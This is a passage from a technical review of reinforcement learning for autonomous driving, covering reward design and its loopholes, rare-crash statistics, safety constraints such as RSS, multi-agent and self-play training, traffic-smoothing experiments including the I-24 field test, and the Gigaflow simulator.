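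Sisask and colleagues found a different loophole. Their penalty applied when a car crossed a line drawn across its own lane at a red light, so the policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA counts a violation differently from their simulator.

The reward also leaves out stop and yield signs, because the map does not distinguish between them and the researchers had no general method for deciding whether a car had yielded. In 63 staged encounters between a car on the main road and one at a stop line, there were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other without learning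 which car had right of way, so they are poorly prepared for human drivers who know the rule.

The discount factor can also undermine a traffic rule. With a discount of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, as in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a ten-second wait at a red light multiplies all later rewards by 0.37, and a one-minute wait by 0.002. A car that ran the light would receive a fixed penalty but avoid this discounting. This is why Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited Gigaflow's red lights to ten seconds.

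Driving benchmarks penalize different things, so their scores don't determine what the reward should have been. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan's score ignores red lights.

### The arithmetic of rare crashes

A crash penalty large enough to make a car drive safely creates a statistical problem, because it also makes the variance of the score very large. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car learning to overtake. Every attempt scores between −1 and 1, except that a crash scores −r. Crashes with probability p lower the average score by pr. With r = 100, a reckless policy that crashes once in 1,000 attempts loses only 0.1 on average, so it still outscores a careful policy if recklessness improves its other attempts by more than that. Keeping the crash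 probability below p requires r to be much larger than 1/p, but the variance of the score is then about pr², which is larger than r.

If the chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000 per episode and the penalty is 100,000, the expected crash penalty per episode is 1. The variance is about 100,000, so the standard deviation is about 316. The average over n episodes has a standard error of 316/√n, so a standard error of 0.1 requires 10 million episodes. About 100 of them will contain a crash, give or take 10, and the estimate is in effect a count of those crashes.

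Learning takes more than this, because the algorithm has to find out which changes to the policy help. To detect a 10% drop in the crash rate at two standard errors, it would need about 80 million episodes with each version of the policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a crash probability of one in a billion, at which a learner would crash once every billion episodes on average. They conclude that the solution has to come from the system's design, not from numerical tricks.

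Fast simulation removes much of the practical difficulty. If an episode lasts 20 seconds, 10 million episodes are about six years of driving. Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight GPUs, so it would need nine minutes to run them. With one crash in a billion episodes and a penalty of a billion, the same precision would take 100 billion episodes, or about two months.

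A designer can also choose which scenes to simulate. Suppose all crashes occur in 1% of scenes and the designer knows which ones. Running only those scenes and dividing the measured cost by 100 gives the same precision with 100,000 episodes instead of 10 million. Lu and colleagues rely on the same idea when they train on the hardest 10% of scenes, and Gigaflow does too when it discards moments from which the policy would learn little. The method saves fewer episodes if some crashes happen in scenes that looked easy.

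More episodes, however, do not correct errors in the simulator. They give a more precise estimate of how often the policy crashes among simulated drivers, but that estimate will be wrong for real traffic if real drivers yield less readily. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Once their policies rarely crashed, any software bugs present accounted for most of the recorded failures, and most of the remaining off-road events came from gaps between lanes in the map files, some under a millimeter wide. The team found such faults by watching recordings of the failures, but recordings cannot reveal a kind of driver that the simulator never contained.

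### Reward conditioning

Reward weights are hard to choose before training because nobody knows what driving they will produce. Reward conditioning postpones the choice. Gigaflow draws a set of weights for each agent at the start of an episode and gives them to the network as extra inputs, so one network learns to drive under many different rewards. After training, the designer can change these inputs and see how the driving changes without retraining.

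Sisask and colleagues checked whether the network responds to these inputs. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 made up a tenth of their traffic, so about 19% of random pairs would include at least one, but 49% of collisions did. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 were 1% of all pairs but had 8% of the collisions. Differences in the weight for leaving the road affected how well vehicles avoided the road edge only below 0.25. The inputs therefore change the driving but do not give fine control over it.

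The designer still has to choose the range of weights. If an 8% crash risk is worth taking even under the highest collision weight used in training, the designer cannot get a stricter policy afterward, because the network was never trained with a higher weight. Distelzweig and colleagues call the method highly effective, but note that designers must now tune the distribution of weights instead of the weights themselves.

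Jaeger and colleagues suspect that learning many policies at once also takes more data. Gigaflow used about a trillion samples to reach 93.8 on val14, while their best model reached 93.12 with a billion. The comparison somewhat favors Jaeger's model, since Gigaflow counts every vehicle's experience separately and never trained on nuPlan. Because Gigaflow's simulator is faster, the two needed similar amounts of computing overall.

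### CaRL and route completion

Jaeger and colleagues prefer to have nothing to trade off. In CaRL, the reward at each step is

rₜ = RCₜ × ∏pₜ − T,

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each factor pₜ is 1 when the car behaves and lower when it breaks a soft rule. It falls to 0 in an oncoming lane or at 8 km/h over the speed limit, and to 0.5 when a collision is less than a second away at current speeds. Serious failures, such as a collision, leaving the road or running a red light, end the episode. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 otherwise. A route contains only 100 points in total, so a car can't collect reward forever by waiting at traffic lights.

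Such a sparse reward gives the policy little feedback, and with 256 samples per update it did worse. On a set of CARLA routes with staged hazards, scored out of 100, the policy trained with CaRL's reward scored 21 and the one trained with Roach's scored 34. With 1,024 samples per update, CaRL's score rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2. The policy trained with Roach's reward got stuck in a local optimum where it didn't drive but still earned reward for its position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches remove noise that would otherwise help the policy escape. Large batches make it practical to train on many machines at once, and with 300 million samples CaRL reached 64.

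On val14, CaRL scored 90.60 in reactive traffic and 91.25 in replayed traffic, the best result for a learned planner in the team's comparison but about 1.5 points below PDM-Closed. The team then trained a version whose reward added up progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same proportions as the nuPlan score. It scored 93.12 and 93.87, beating PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic, but it also had twice as much training data, so the new reward may not explain the whole gain. In CARLA, that kind of reward made the driving worse because a parked car gets full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision. In nuPlan, the car can't simply stay parked because scenes begin at the human driver's speed.

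CaRL's simple reward fails Knox and colleagues' first test because it scores a crash halfway along the route (50 − 1 = 49 points) above staying parked (0 points). The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of future progress, but discounting shrinks that loss. In CARLA, the training routes are 1 km long, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, all future progress is therefore worth only about 4.6 points after discounting. Waiting three seconds for a gap loses 1.2 points, while a crash loses 5.6, including the 1-point penalty. Going at once therefore has the higher expected return unless the chance of a crash is above 21%.

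The soft penalty for time to collision corrects this. If the car passes so close that a collision is less than a second away, its reward is halved for the next 500 steps. It loses 2.3 points, more than it would lose by waiting. CaRL's safety at a tight gap therefore depends on a hand-picked factor and a one-second forecast, though Roach's reward involves far more such choices.

### Hard constraints

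The alternative is to take safety out of the reward and forbid certain behavior outright. Every version of this approach depends on assumptions about the other drivers.

| Method | What it rules out | What must be true of other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Action filter | Actions that lead to a predicted crash | They move as the filter predicts |
| Planner with hard constraints | Paths that come close to another car's predicted path | They follow the predicted paths |
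| Safe-distance rule | Hitting the car ahead | It brakes no harder than an assumed limit, and nobody cuts into the gap |
| Rule-based fallback | Continuing with a plan that ends in a forecast crash | In PDM-Closed's forecast, they keep their speed and direction |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy in two. The learned part chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position on the road and, for each nearby car, whether to give way, go first or keep clear. A planner that does not learn then finds the path that best fits these desires, under the constraints that the host car stays on the road and never comes close to where another car is predicted to be at nearly the same moment. The reward has to cover only comfort and negotiation, so it needs no enormous penalty, which removes the variance problem.

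The team demonstrated this on a double merge, where cars from two roads have to cross each other's paths, but did not report a crash rate. The planner looked one second ahead. A car at 16 m/s, the speed the paper assumes, needs two seconds to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². A path that is clear for one second can therefore end where a crash is unavoidable, unless the constraints also cover what happens next.

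A simpler approach is to filter out dangerous actions. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper on lane changes, a safety supervisor does this during training, which reduced collisions from 8.6% of training episodes to none. The filtered policy also improved faster early on, because crashes no longer cut its episodes short. The supervisor limits what the policy can try, but according to the paper this does no harm, since the car should avoid those actions anyway. However, a policy trained this way has never experienced a crash, so it would probably have learned little that could help if the filter misjudged a real driver.

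Safe-distance rules replace a prediction with a worst case. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out a system of such rules, known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a host at speed v behind a car at speed u, the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

The host may take a time ρ to respond, during which it accelerates at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than B. With both cars at 25 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 58 meters. If the host is guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² or harder, 16 meters are enough. The rule is proven, but its usefulness depends on these numbers. Cautious values leave a gap that other drivers will fill, while less cautious ones fail if the car ahead stops harder than expected, for example by hitting something.

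The rule is especially restrictive in the dense merge that Bouton and colleagues simulated, where gaps were sometimes under 2 meters. With the first set of numbers, the rule requires 5.7 meters at 5 m/s. A host that obeyed it could not enter until another driver made room, so it would still need a learned policy, or some other method, to persuade a driver to do so.

Rule-based layers can improve a car's progress as well as its safety. PLUTO, a planner trained by imitation, proposes several paths, and PDM-Closed's simulation and scoring step can choose among them. In Jaeger and colleagues' comparison on val14, that step raised PLUTO's score from 88.74 to 92.63 in replayed traffic and from 77.97 to 89.66 in reactive traffic. In reactive traffic, the rules helped mostly by keeping the car from getting stuck. The progress component rose from 74.56 to 86.11, while the component for avoiding at-fault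 collisions rose only from 96.69 to 97.09.

Wu and colleagues use no fallback planner in TerraZero. The policy loses reward for breaking traffic rules in training, and nothing overrides it in testing. TerraZero's leading score on val14 is good evidence about ordinary driving but very weak evidence about rare crashes, since the test has only 1,118 scenes. A planner that crashed once in 100,000 scenes and one that crashed ten times as often would most likely both finish the test without a crash.

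## Training several vehicles together, with and without communication

The hard constraints in the previous section all rest on assumptions about other drivers. When some of the other vehicles are automated too, a designer can train them as a group and no longer has to guess how they will behave. But each vehicle is then part of the others' environment, so the problem each one is solving keeps changing as the others learn.

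### Why the environment shifts

A car that learns alone faces fixed transition probabilities. With two learners, the probability that the first car's action a₁ leads to state s′ is

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | o₂) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

summed over the second car's possible actions a₂. The physics P stays the same throughout training, but the second car's policy π₂ changes with every update, so P₁ changes too. The first car is then no longer solving an MDP. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

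The earlier merge game, where each car receives −10 for a crash, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the main-road car yields 90% of the time early in training. Going then earns the ramp car 0.8 on average and waiting earns 0.1, so the ramp car learns to go. If the main-road car later learns to yield only 60% of the time, going earns −2.8 on average. The ramp car's estimate of 0.8, which was correct for the earlier traffic, is now too high by 3.6, more than the largest reward in the game.

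Algorithms that reuse old experience have the most trouble, because much of their stored data describes cars whose driving has since changed. Experience replay, which Tram and colleagues needed for their single learner, can therefore work poorly when several cars learn together. PPO discards its data after a few passes, and most of the studies below use PPO or its predecessor TRPO.

Training cars together also makes it harder to assign credit. If twenty cars share one reward for overall traffic flow, a car that brakes at the right moment may still get a lower reward because another car braked at the wrong one.

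### Five ways to train a group

The main approaches differ in what information they need, and the need in training can be very different from the need on the road.

| Approach | Information needed in training | Information needed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | Each car's own observations and reward | Own sensors |
| Joint learner | Everything that all the cars observe | The same, sent to one computer that returns a command to each car at every step |
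| Centralized training with decentralized execution | The full state of the simulation, for the value network only | Own sensors |
| Parameter sharing | The pooled experience of all the cars | Own sensors and a copy of the shared network |
| Mean-field approximation | The average behavior of the surrounding vehicles | An estimate of that average |

Independent learners treat each other as part of the environment and do nothing to correct for the way it shifts as the others learn. A joint learner removes this shift because a single policy controls every automated car and the rest of the traffic behaves in a fixed way. However, the set of possible actions becomes huge. *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* (Yan, König and Burgard, 2024) uses a simulated lane closure as a test, where up to 16 automated cars each choose among six actions, giving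 up to 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, combinations per step.

In centralized training with decentralized execution, the value network, or critic, can receive everything in the simulation, including vehicles the car could never detect, because PPO and similar algorithms need the critic only in training. Suppose the ramp car crashes because a hidden car sped up. A critic that received the hidden car's speed would already have predicted a low return, so the algorithm would not attribute the crash to the ramp car's last action. The other cars' policies still change during training, but the algorithm no longer has to treat everything they do as noise.

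With parameter sharing, every automated car runs a copy of one network, but the cars can still behave differently because they observe different things. Each car's experience improves the shared policy, so training needs less simulated time. If copies of the policy control all the traffic, this becomes self-play, though self-play usually aims to improve individual driving skill. On real roads, companies would probably share a policy only within their own fleets. Two fleets that had learned different merging conventions could then clash, like the two training runs in the earlier merge example.

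The mean-field approximation replaces Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which depends on every car's action, with Q(s, aᵢ, ā), where aᵢ is the car's own action and ā is the average action of its neighbors. Ten neighbors with six actions each have about 60 million joint choices, but the average needs only the share of neighbors taking each action. The approximation works well in a traffic jam, where it hardly matters which of fifty cars is braking, but poorly at a merge, where the driver behind the gap matters far more than the other neighbors and the average hides what that driver is doing.

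Many designs combine several of these approaches. The one by Yan and colleagues uses a fully informed critic and one shared policy.

In *Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Control with Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wei, Liu and colleagues compared three designs on a simulated ring road with 3, 6 or 9 automated cars. In the first, the cars shared a policy and each used only its own speed and distance to the car ahead. In the second, one policy controlled all the automated cars jointly. In the third, each car used its own observations plus the states of the nearest automated cars in front and behind. With few automated cars, both cooperative designs did about 1.3 times as well as the shared policy, and the gap narrowed as the number rose. They recommend the neighbor-based design when there are enough automated cars, because it needs much less communication. They describe communication between all pairs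 of cars as growing exponentially, but it grows with the square of the number of cars, from 3 pairs among 3 cars to 36 pairs among 9.

The reported speeds make the experiment hard to trust. The ring is 230 meters long and carries 33 cars, 30 of them human-driven and the rest automated. If each car is 5 meters long, the gaps between them average about 2 meters, the distance at which simulated drivers in this kind of model stand still. Yet the reported average speeds approach 30 m/s. The experiment is at best weak evidence about how the designs rank.

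### What radio adds when few cars have it

An automated car with vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio could transmit its planned path as well as its position, speed and braking, which would show whether it will yield. A human-driven car's radio cannot transmit the driver's intentions. Vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) communication adds data such as traffic-light timing, and roadside equipment with cameras can also report cars that have no radio.

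V2V works only if both vehicles have it. If a share p of vehicles are connected and they are mixed randomly into traffic, two adjacent vehicles are both connected with probability p², and at least one of the five vehicles ahead is connected with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

| Share connected | Both cars in an adjacent pair | At least one of the five ahead | Average number of cars to the next connected one |
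|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16% | 18% | 25 |
| 10% | 1% | 41% | 10 |
| 30% | 9% | 83% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 97% | 2 |

When 10% of vehicles are connected, only one adjacent pair in a hundred can exchange messages. If a connected car wants to merge, there is a 10% chance that the car it must negotiate with is connected too. But a warning about braking further ahead can come from any of several cars, and there is a 41% chance that at least one of the next five can send it. Radio should therefore become useful for warnings and traffic data long before it is useful for negotiating a gap. These figures assume random mixing, so connected vehicles that travel together, such as trucks in a convoy, would have higher chances.

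Roadside signs reach drivers whose vehicles have no communication radio. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) uses such signs, with learned controllers setting the speed limit on a real road. The paper also notes that most earlier field experiments with RL in transportation had used connected and automated vehicles.

Messages can also arrive late or not at all. A receiver can correct for a short delay by assuming that the sender kept its last speed. If the sender was braking at 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds leaves an error of 3 centimeters in position and 0.6 m/s in speed. After a full second without messages, the errors are 3 meters and 6 m/s. Short delays should therefore do little harm, but a truck that blocks the signal for a second could endanger a car following closely. Because losses like this come in runs, the average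 loss rate is a poor measure of the risk.

Simulated traffic studies often leave this out. Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, trained automated cars in six kinds of traffic system and typically improved on human driving by 15 to 60%, but they assumed ideal communication throughout. Wei and colleagues left the effect of delay to future work. A joint learner depends most on ideal communication, because a missing message removes part of the input it needs to command every car.

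### Smoothing traffic on a ring road

The best-known results in this field concern traffic flow rather than the skill of a single car. In a classic experiment, 22 people drove around a 230-meter circular track, and a stop-and-go wave formed although nothing blocked the road. Small variations in speed grow as each driver reacts a little too strongly to the car ahead. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a later experiment with real cars, replacing one of the 22 drivers with a hand-written speed controller cut speed variance by 50 to 80% and fuel use by 20 to 40%.

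In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) trained a controller for that one car in simulation. The other 21 cars used the IDM with added noise. The policy received the car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the gap between them. The reward combined the average speed of all 22 cars with a penalty for acceleration.

On a 260-meter track, 22 cars, each 5 meters long, leave gaps of 6.8 meters. The simulated drivers are set to keep a gap of 2 meters plus the distance they cover in one second, so the best steady speed is about 4.8 m/s. The learned controller came close to this limit, while the hand-written controller from the field experiment reached 4.15 m/s. The learned controller also worked on tracks somewhat shorter and longer than those it had trained on.

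It did so with a network of two layers of three units and no memory. A version with memory reached the steady speed sooner. Giving the policy more information slowed training to about 24 hours, compared with 6. On a single-lane ring, the gap and the two speeds contain most of what a driver can act on, which makes these results less surprising. The memoryless policy left the largest gaps of the controllers compared, and on a road with several lanes other drivers would probably move into them.

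The abstract of *Flow* reports a much broader result, with average speeds at least 40% above human driving in every setting when only 5 to 10% of cars are automated. The paper's list of further experiments does not support this claim.

| Simulated road | Cars | Automated | Gain in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-lane ring | 22 | 3 (14%) | 4% |
| One-lane ring | 22 | 11 (50%) | 27% |
| Two-lane ring | 44 | 6 (14%) | 6% |
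| Figure eight with a crossing | 14 | 1 (7%) | 57% |
| Figure eight with a crossing | 14 | 14 (100%) | 150% |

Only the figure eight with one automated car meets the description. The 6% gain on the two-lane ring is measured against perfectly steady traffic, so the gain over stop-and-go traffic would be larger. This dependence on the baseline is also a reason not to quote 40% as a general finding. The policy in these experiments received the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, so the results don't show what cars could do with only their own sensors. The evidence for partial observation comes from the ring with a single automated car.

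The same research group also simulated roads other than rings. *Autonomous vehicles for social good* (Vinitsky, 2019) models the approach to the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. One computer controlled the automated cars, which made up a tenth of the traffic. They learned to hold back the cars behind them, much like traffic lights on a ramp, and 35% more vehicles got through. But a reward for total flow doesn't account for fairness, and Vinitsky points out that the policy can raise throughput by blocking a lane completely, which would enrage the drivers stuck in it.

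Jang and colleagues describe a simulation of a real California freeway in which several cars learned without communicating. Each used only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. When 10% of the cars were automated, average fuel consumption for all traffic fell by 25%, and the road carried as many vehicles as before.

### Intersections and bottlenecks

Automated cars have more influence at an intersection, because a car that stops at the line also holds up everyone behind it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, Yan and Wu (2021) simulated intersections with no traffic lights and no turning vehicles. All the automated cars shared one policy, which chose between accelerating, braking and holding speed. The reward was the number of vehicles leaving the road network, minus five for each collision.

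The automated cars learned to act like traffic lights, though they weren't directly rewarded for it. One at the front of a lane would wait while a group crossed from the other direction, then lead its own group across. Yan and Wu compared the number of vehicles getting through with the number under the best fixed signal timing they could find for each level of traffic. Where two one-way streams crossed, the cars came closest to matching the signals when 33% were automated. Where traffic came from four directions, 50% did significantly better than 33%. With 10%, there might be only three automated cars in the network at a time, too few to hold back traffic in the lanes. With 100%, there could be 30, and Yan and Wu believe the difficulty was training so many to cooperate.

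These results depend on how the cars were arranged. With a third of the traffic automated and the automated cars evenly spaced, there were never more than two human drivers in a row. If the automated cars were placed at random, the next three vehicles would all be human-driven 30% of the time, and the policy would have less control over who crossed. The crash penalty is also low, since apart from the delay it causes, a collision cancels out the reward for only five extra vehicles getting through.

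Each car also needs to know the speed and position of the first and last vehicle in certain groups on the other approaches. Yan and Wu call these observations local, but a car's own sensors often could not detect the end of a queue on another street. Connected automated cars could collect much of this information by radio, because an automated car leads every group and the last car of a group is usually just ahead of the next automated one.

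Yan and colleagues' 2024 study tested the value of shared information. The critic received data on every vehicle on the map, while each automated car's policy received data only on vehicles within 100 meters or, in other runs, 50 meters. In the comparison system, every automated car used the full state and passed information to the others inside the network. The reward counted the vehicles that got through and weighted those that had spent longer on the road differently, to balance fairness against efficiency. The results below are for 10% automated cars and a range of 100 meters, as a share of the vehicles that arrived.

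| Simulated road | Vehicles per hour | No control | Own observations | Full information | Signal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way intersection | 2,000 | 65.5% | 78.4% | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| Four-way intersection | 2,000 | 67.2% | 72.5% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| Four lanes narrowing to one | 2,000 | 78.1% | 95.1% | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| Highway on-ramp | 4,000 | 88.3% | 88.8% | 88.8% | Not tested |

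Full information added about one point at best, and it did slightly worse at the four-way intersection. Since a policy can ignore extra information, the worse result must come from training. Yan and colleagues suggest that distant vehicles make the optimization harder and contribute little. But where lanes narrowed, cutting the range to 50 meters lowered throughput from 95.1% to 85.3%. Traffic signals outperformed the automated cars at both intersections, although the signal system there had full information and assumed 80% automated traffic.

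Throughput at the on-ramp barely improved because the simulated drivers already merged well. When Yan and colleagues made the automated cars cautious, so that they braked more gently and were reluctant to accept small gaps, the cars queued at the end of the ramp, and human drivers went around them and forced their way in. With 80% cautious cars, the queue blocked the merging lane, and only about 30% of the ramp traffic got through. Training the cautious cars to cooperate tripled that share, with automated cars on the highway giving up a little time to keep the merge clear. This is a good argument for group training, since making cars safer one at a time can make traffic worse. However, the simulator prevented collisions, so the study cannot show whether cooperation is as safe as waiting.

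### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a consortium called CIRCLES tested this work on I-24, a busy highway near Nashville (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). Over five morning rush hours, trained drivers steered 100 ordinary cars (Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s) along fixed routes while software controlled only the cars' speed. Earlier that year, Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues, three of whom were also on the I-24 team, had written that they did not expect policies to transfer from simulation to real traffic in the near future. CIRCLES got learned controllers onto the road partly by leaving out steering, lane changes and negotiation.

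Each car reported its speed and position to a central server once a second over the cellular network and received target speeds in return. The cars did not communicate with each other. The server also used a commercial feed of average traffic speeds from INRIX, which covered the road in segments of about half a mile and was about three minutes old. Stop-and-go waves typically move backward along a highway at 15 to 20 km/h, so in three minutes a wave travels 750 meters to a kilometer, or about one segment. The feed can therefore show that there is congestion ahead, but not exactly where the next wave is.

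Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) explain how they trained one of the controllers for this highway in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its policy received the car's current speed and its speed over the last half second, the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it, and the server's target speeds for the car's position and for points 200 meters, 500 meters and 1 kilometer ahead.

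The team trained the policy in a one-lane simulator. A lead car replayed a real drive on I-24, an automated car followed it, and 24 IDM drivers followed the automated car. The team chose settings that made these drivers unstable below 18 m/s, so that they amplified waves as people do. The reward penalized the fuel use of all 25 cars, hard acceleration and large gaps. Without the last penalty, the automated car could have saved fuel by stopping. Training with PPO took about six hours on 90 processors and used a critic that also received simulator data such as the fuel consumed so far.

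Only one car learned, so its environment did not shift as other cars learned. Training a single car is a reasonable simplification at the 4% share the team planned for, because about 24 human drivers separate one automated car from the next. A hand-written rule overrode the policy and braked if a collision was less than six seconds away, and another made the car speed up if the gap grew too large.

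On the recorded drive with the strongest waves, automating 4% of the cars raised the average miles per gallon of all the traffic by 20%, or by 15.4% when simulated drivers could change lanes. The 15.4% gain means 13.3% less fuel, although Lichtlé and colleagues describe it as a cut of over 15% in energy use. On the calmest drive, miles per gallon rose by 4 to 6%.

Only a small part of this gain came from the server's information. On the drive with the strongest waves, the gain was 20% with it and 16.9% without it. Jang and colleagues describe a separate controller that gave a similar result. Over ten simulated scenarios, an expert program that used downstream traffic data saved 16.6% of energy, and a network that copied it using only local sensors saved 14.5%. Together with the intersection results, this suggests that connectivity matters less for traffic flow than one might expect. To smooth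 a wave, a car mostly needs to leave room and react gently, which it can do with its own radar.

Only the RAV4s accepted acceleration commands. The other two models let the software change only their cruise control settings, so Jang and colleagues also developed learned controllers that adjust those settings. They compared candidate controllers in simulation with 4% of cars automated, then chose which to deploy. The table shows the results for the combination they chose, recalculated as changes from traffic without automated cars.

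| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Vehicles getting through | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17.5% | +1.7% | −2.1% |
| Free-flowing | No change | +1.6% | +0.3% |

The combination switched between a controller for low speeds and one for high speeds. The low-speed controller alone would have cut fuel use by 25% in free-flowing traffic, but largely by making everyone drive 28% slower. Fuel savings from this kind of system can therefore be judged only together with the effect on speed.

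On the road, almost 300 cameras recorded traffic along a stretch of the highway. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports that the field data suggest energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. This agrees well with the simulation, but it is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The cameras recorded movement, not fuel use, so fuel use for the human-driven cars has to be estimated with a model. Nobody could repeat the same morning without the automated cars, and traffic varies a great deal from day to day.

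The result also cannot be attributed to RL alone. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) notes that the team tested several controllers during the week, some based on mathematical models and some on AI. Lee and colleagues designed the system to let them choose a controller using the previous day's data. The test is strong evidence that a learned speed controller can run on ordinary cars in dense traffic, but only suggestive evidence of how much of the smoothing came from RL.

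Differences between car models remain a problem for wider use. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) trains a single car to damp traffic waves, and varies its mass, air resistance, engine response and tire grip so that the policy has to adapt to a vehicle whose behavior it doesn't know in advance.

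## Large-scale self-play for driving

Parameter sharing becomes self-play when copies of one policy drive every car on the road. Training can then begin without a model of human drivers, and the other cars drive better as the learner improves, just as the opponents got stronger in Go and Dota 2. Of the methods researchers have tried on simulated roads, this is the closest to the one that worked in games.

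### A merge with a growing cast

Tang tried self-play on a single stretch of road, a "zipper" merge traced from a satellite image, where many cars in the left lane need to move right and most cars in the right lane need to move left. Each car starts in one of three places, heads for one of three exits chosen at random, and shares the road with up to ten others. The policy controls acceleration, steering and turn signals. The reward for a successful merge is 100. Tang started the collision penalty at 100 and raised it to 500 over the first 1,000 updates, the kind of schedule that Knox and colleagues later recommended.

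Tang first trained one policy with PPO among rule-based cars, which kept their lanes and merged when a gap was large enough. The policy overfitted to the behavior of those cars. Tang then replaced some of the rule-based cars with copies of the trained policy, trained again, and kept adding newer copies to what the paper calls a "zoo". The rate of successful merges rose from 63% to over 98%.

The policy also learned to yield, overtake and use its turn signals. Signaling carried a small penalty, so the policy presumably kept doing it because other cars responded. The reward did not tie a left signal to a move left, so a population made only of copies of the policy could have settled on some other meaning. The rule-based cars still in the traffic also signaled, which may have preserved the usual meaning.

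At a 98% success rate, one merge in fifty still fails, though the failures include cars that ran out of time or left the road. Tang hoped to train a separate policy for each difficult scenario and combine them to handle a full drive. About five years later, Gigaflow trained one policy on all its scenarios at once.

### Gigaflow's world

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each world. The policy chooses actions for 2.6 million road users at a time, or about 68 per world. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built the worlds from only eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road in total. They randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored the maps, so the policy rarely encounters the same junction twice. Mirroring a map also turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic.

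The simulator places the agents at random points on the road and gives each a destination anywhere on the map, often with waypoints along the way. It has no scripted situations. Traffic jams form when many agents need the same junction, and accidents become obstacles that the others have to get around. As training progressed, the team observed agents taking turns at merges, working their way out of gridlock and making multi-point turns to avoid a blocked road.

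Each simulation step covers about 0.3 seconds of driving. The system simulates and learns from 4.4 billion steps an hour, so the full run of a trillion steps took under ten days. In that time the agents drove 1.6 billion km, over about 9,500 years of simulated time. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million km, the run would cost less than $8,000.

The early experience was poor. In the first 10 billion steps, the agents covered 3 million km, or 0.3 meters per step, which is a slow walking pace. They averaged about 19 km/h over the whole run.

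### One small network and a filter

A single network with six million parameters, about a twenty-sixth as many as the OpenAI Five policy, controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. The network receives the size and handling of the vehicle it controls, along with the randomized reward weights described earlier, so the same parameters can drive a truck cautiously or a bicycle hastily. It processes nearby road users as a set, so the order in which they are listed in the input does not affect the action.

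Sharing one network also makes the simulator fast, because the GPUs can process all the agents in a single batch. If every road user had its own policy, the GPUs would have to run many networks at each step.

The agents are trained using PPO with one important addition, called advantage filtering. Once the agents can drive, most of their experience is uneventful and contributes almost nothing to learning. If the value network predicts a return of 0.80 for a car on a clear road and the car then collects 0.80, the advantage is zero, so the sample does not make the action more or less probable. If another car cuts in, the driver brakes late and the return is only 0.30, the advantage is −0.5 and the update makes late braking less likely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard the samples whose advantage is close to zero, up to 80% of the total, and train on the rest. They report that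 this speeds up learning without requiring more simulated driving.

The trained policy acts without searching ahead. AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 rating points when its network chose moves without search, but Gigaflow's network seems to have learned a good deal of planning. In one test, the policy took a different route to avoid an obstruction 156 meters down the road. In others, it circled the block when traffic made a three-point turn awkward, or changed lanes when a car cut in. The value network also learned to recognize dangerous positions. It gives a low value to a stationary car in the path of another moving at 36 km/h. As the first car's speed increases, the dangerous area shifts to the road behind the other car.

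### Which skills appeared at which scale

To find out when the policy acquired these abilities, the team tested saved versions of it 100 times each in a staged lane closure, where an accident forces several lanes into one. The times in the table are calculated assuming the full rate of 4.4 billion steps an hour.

| Training steps | Time to reach them | Behavior at the lane closure |
|---|---|---|
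| 100 million | About 80 seconds | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 14 minutes | Cars drive forward and avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
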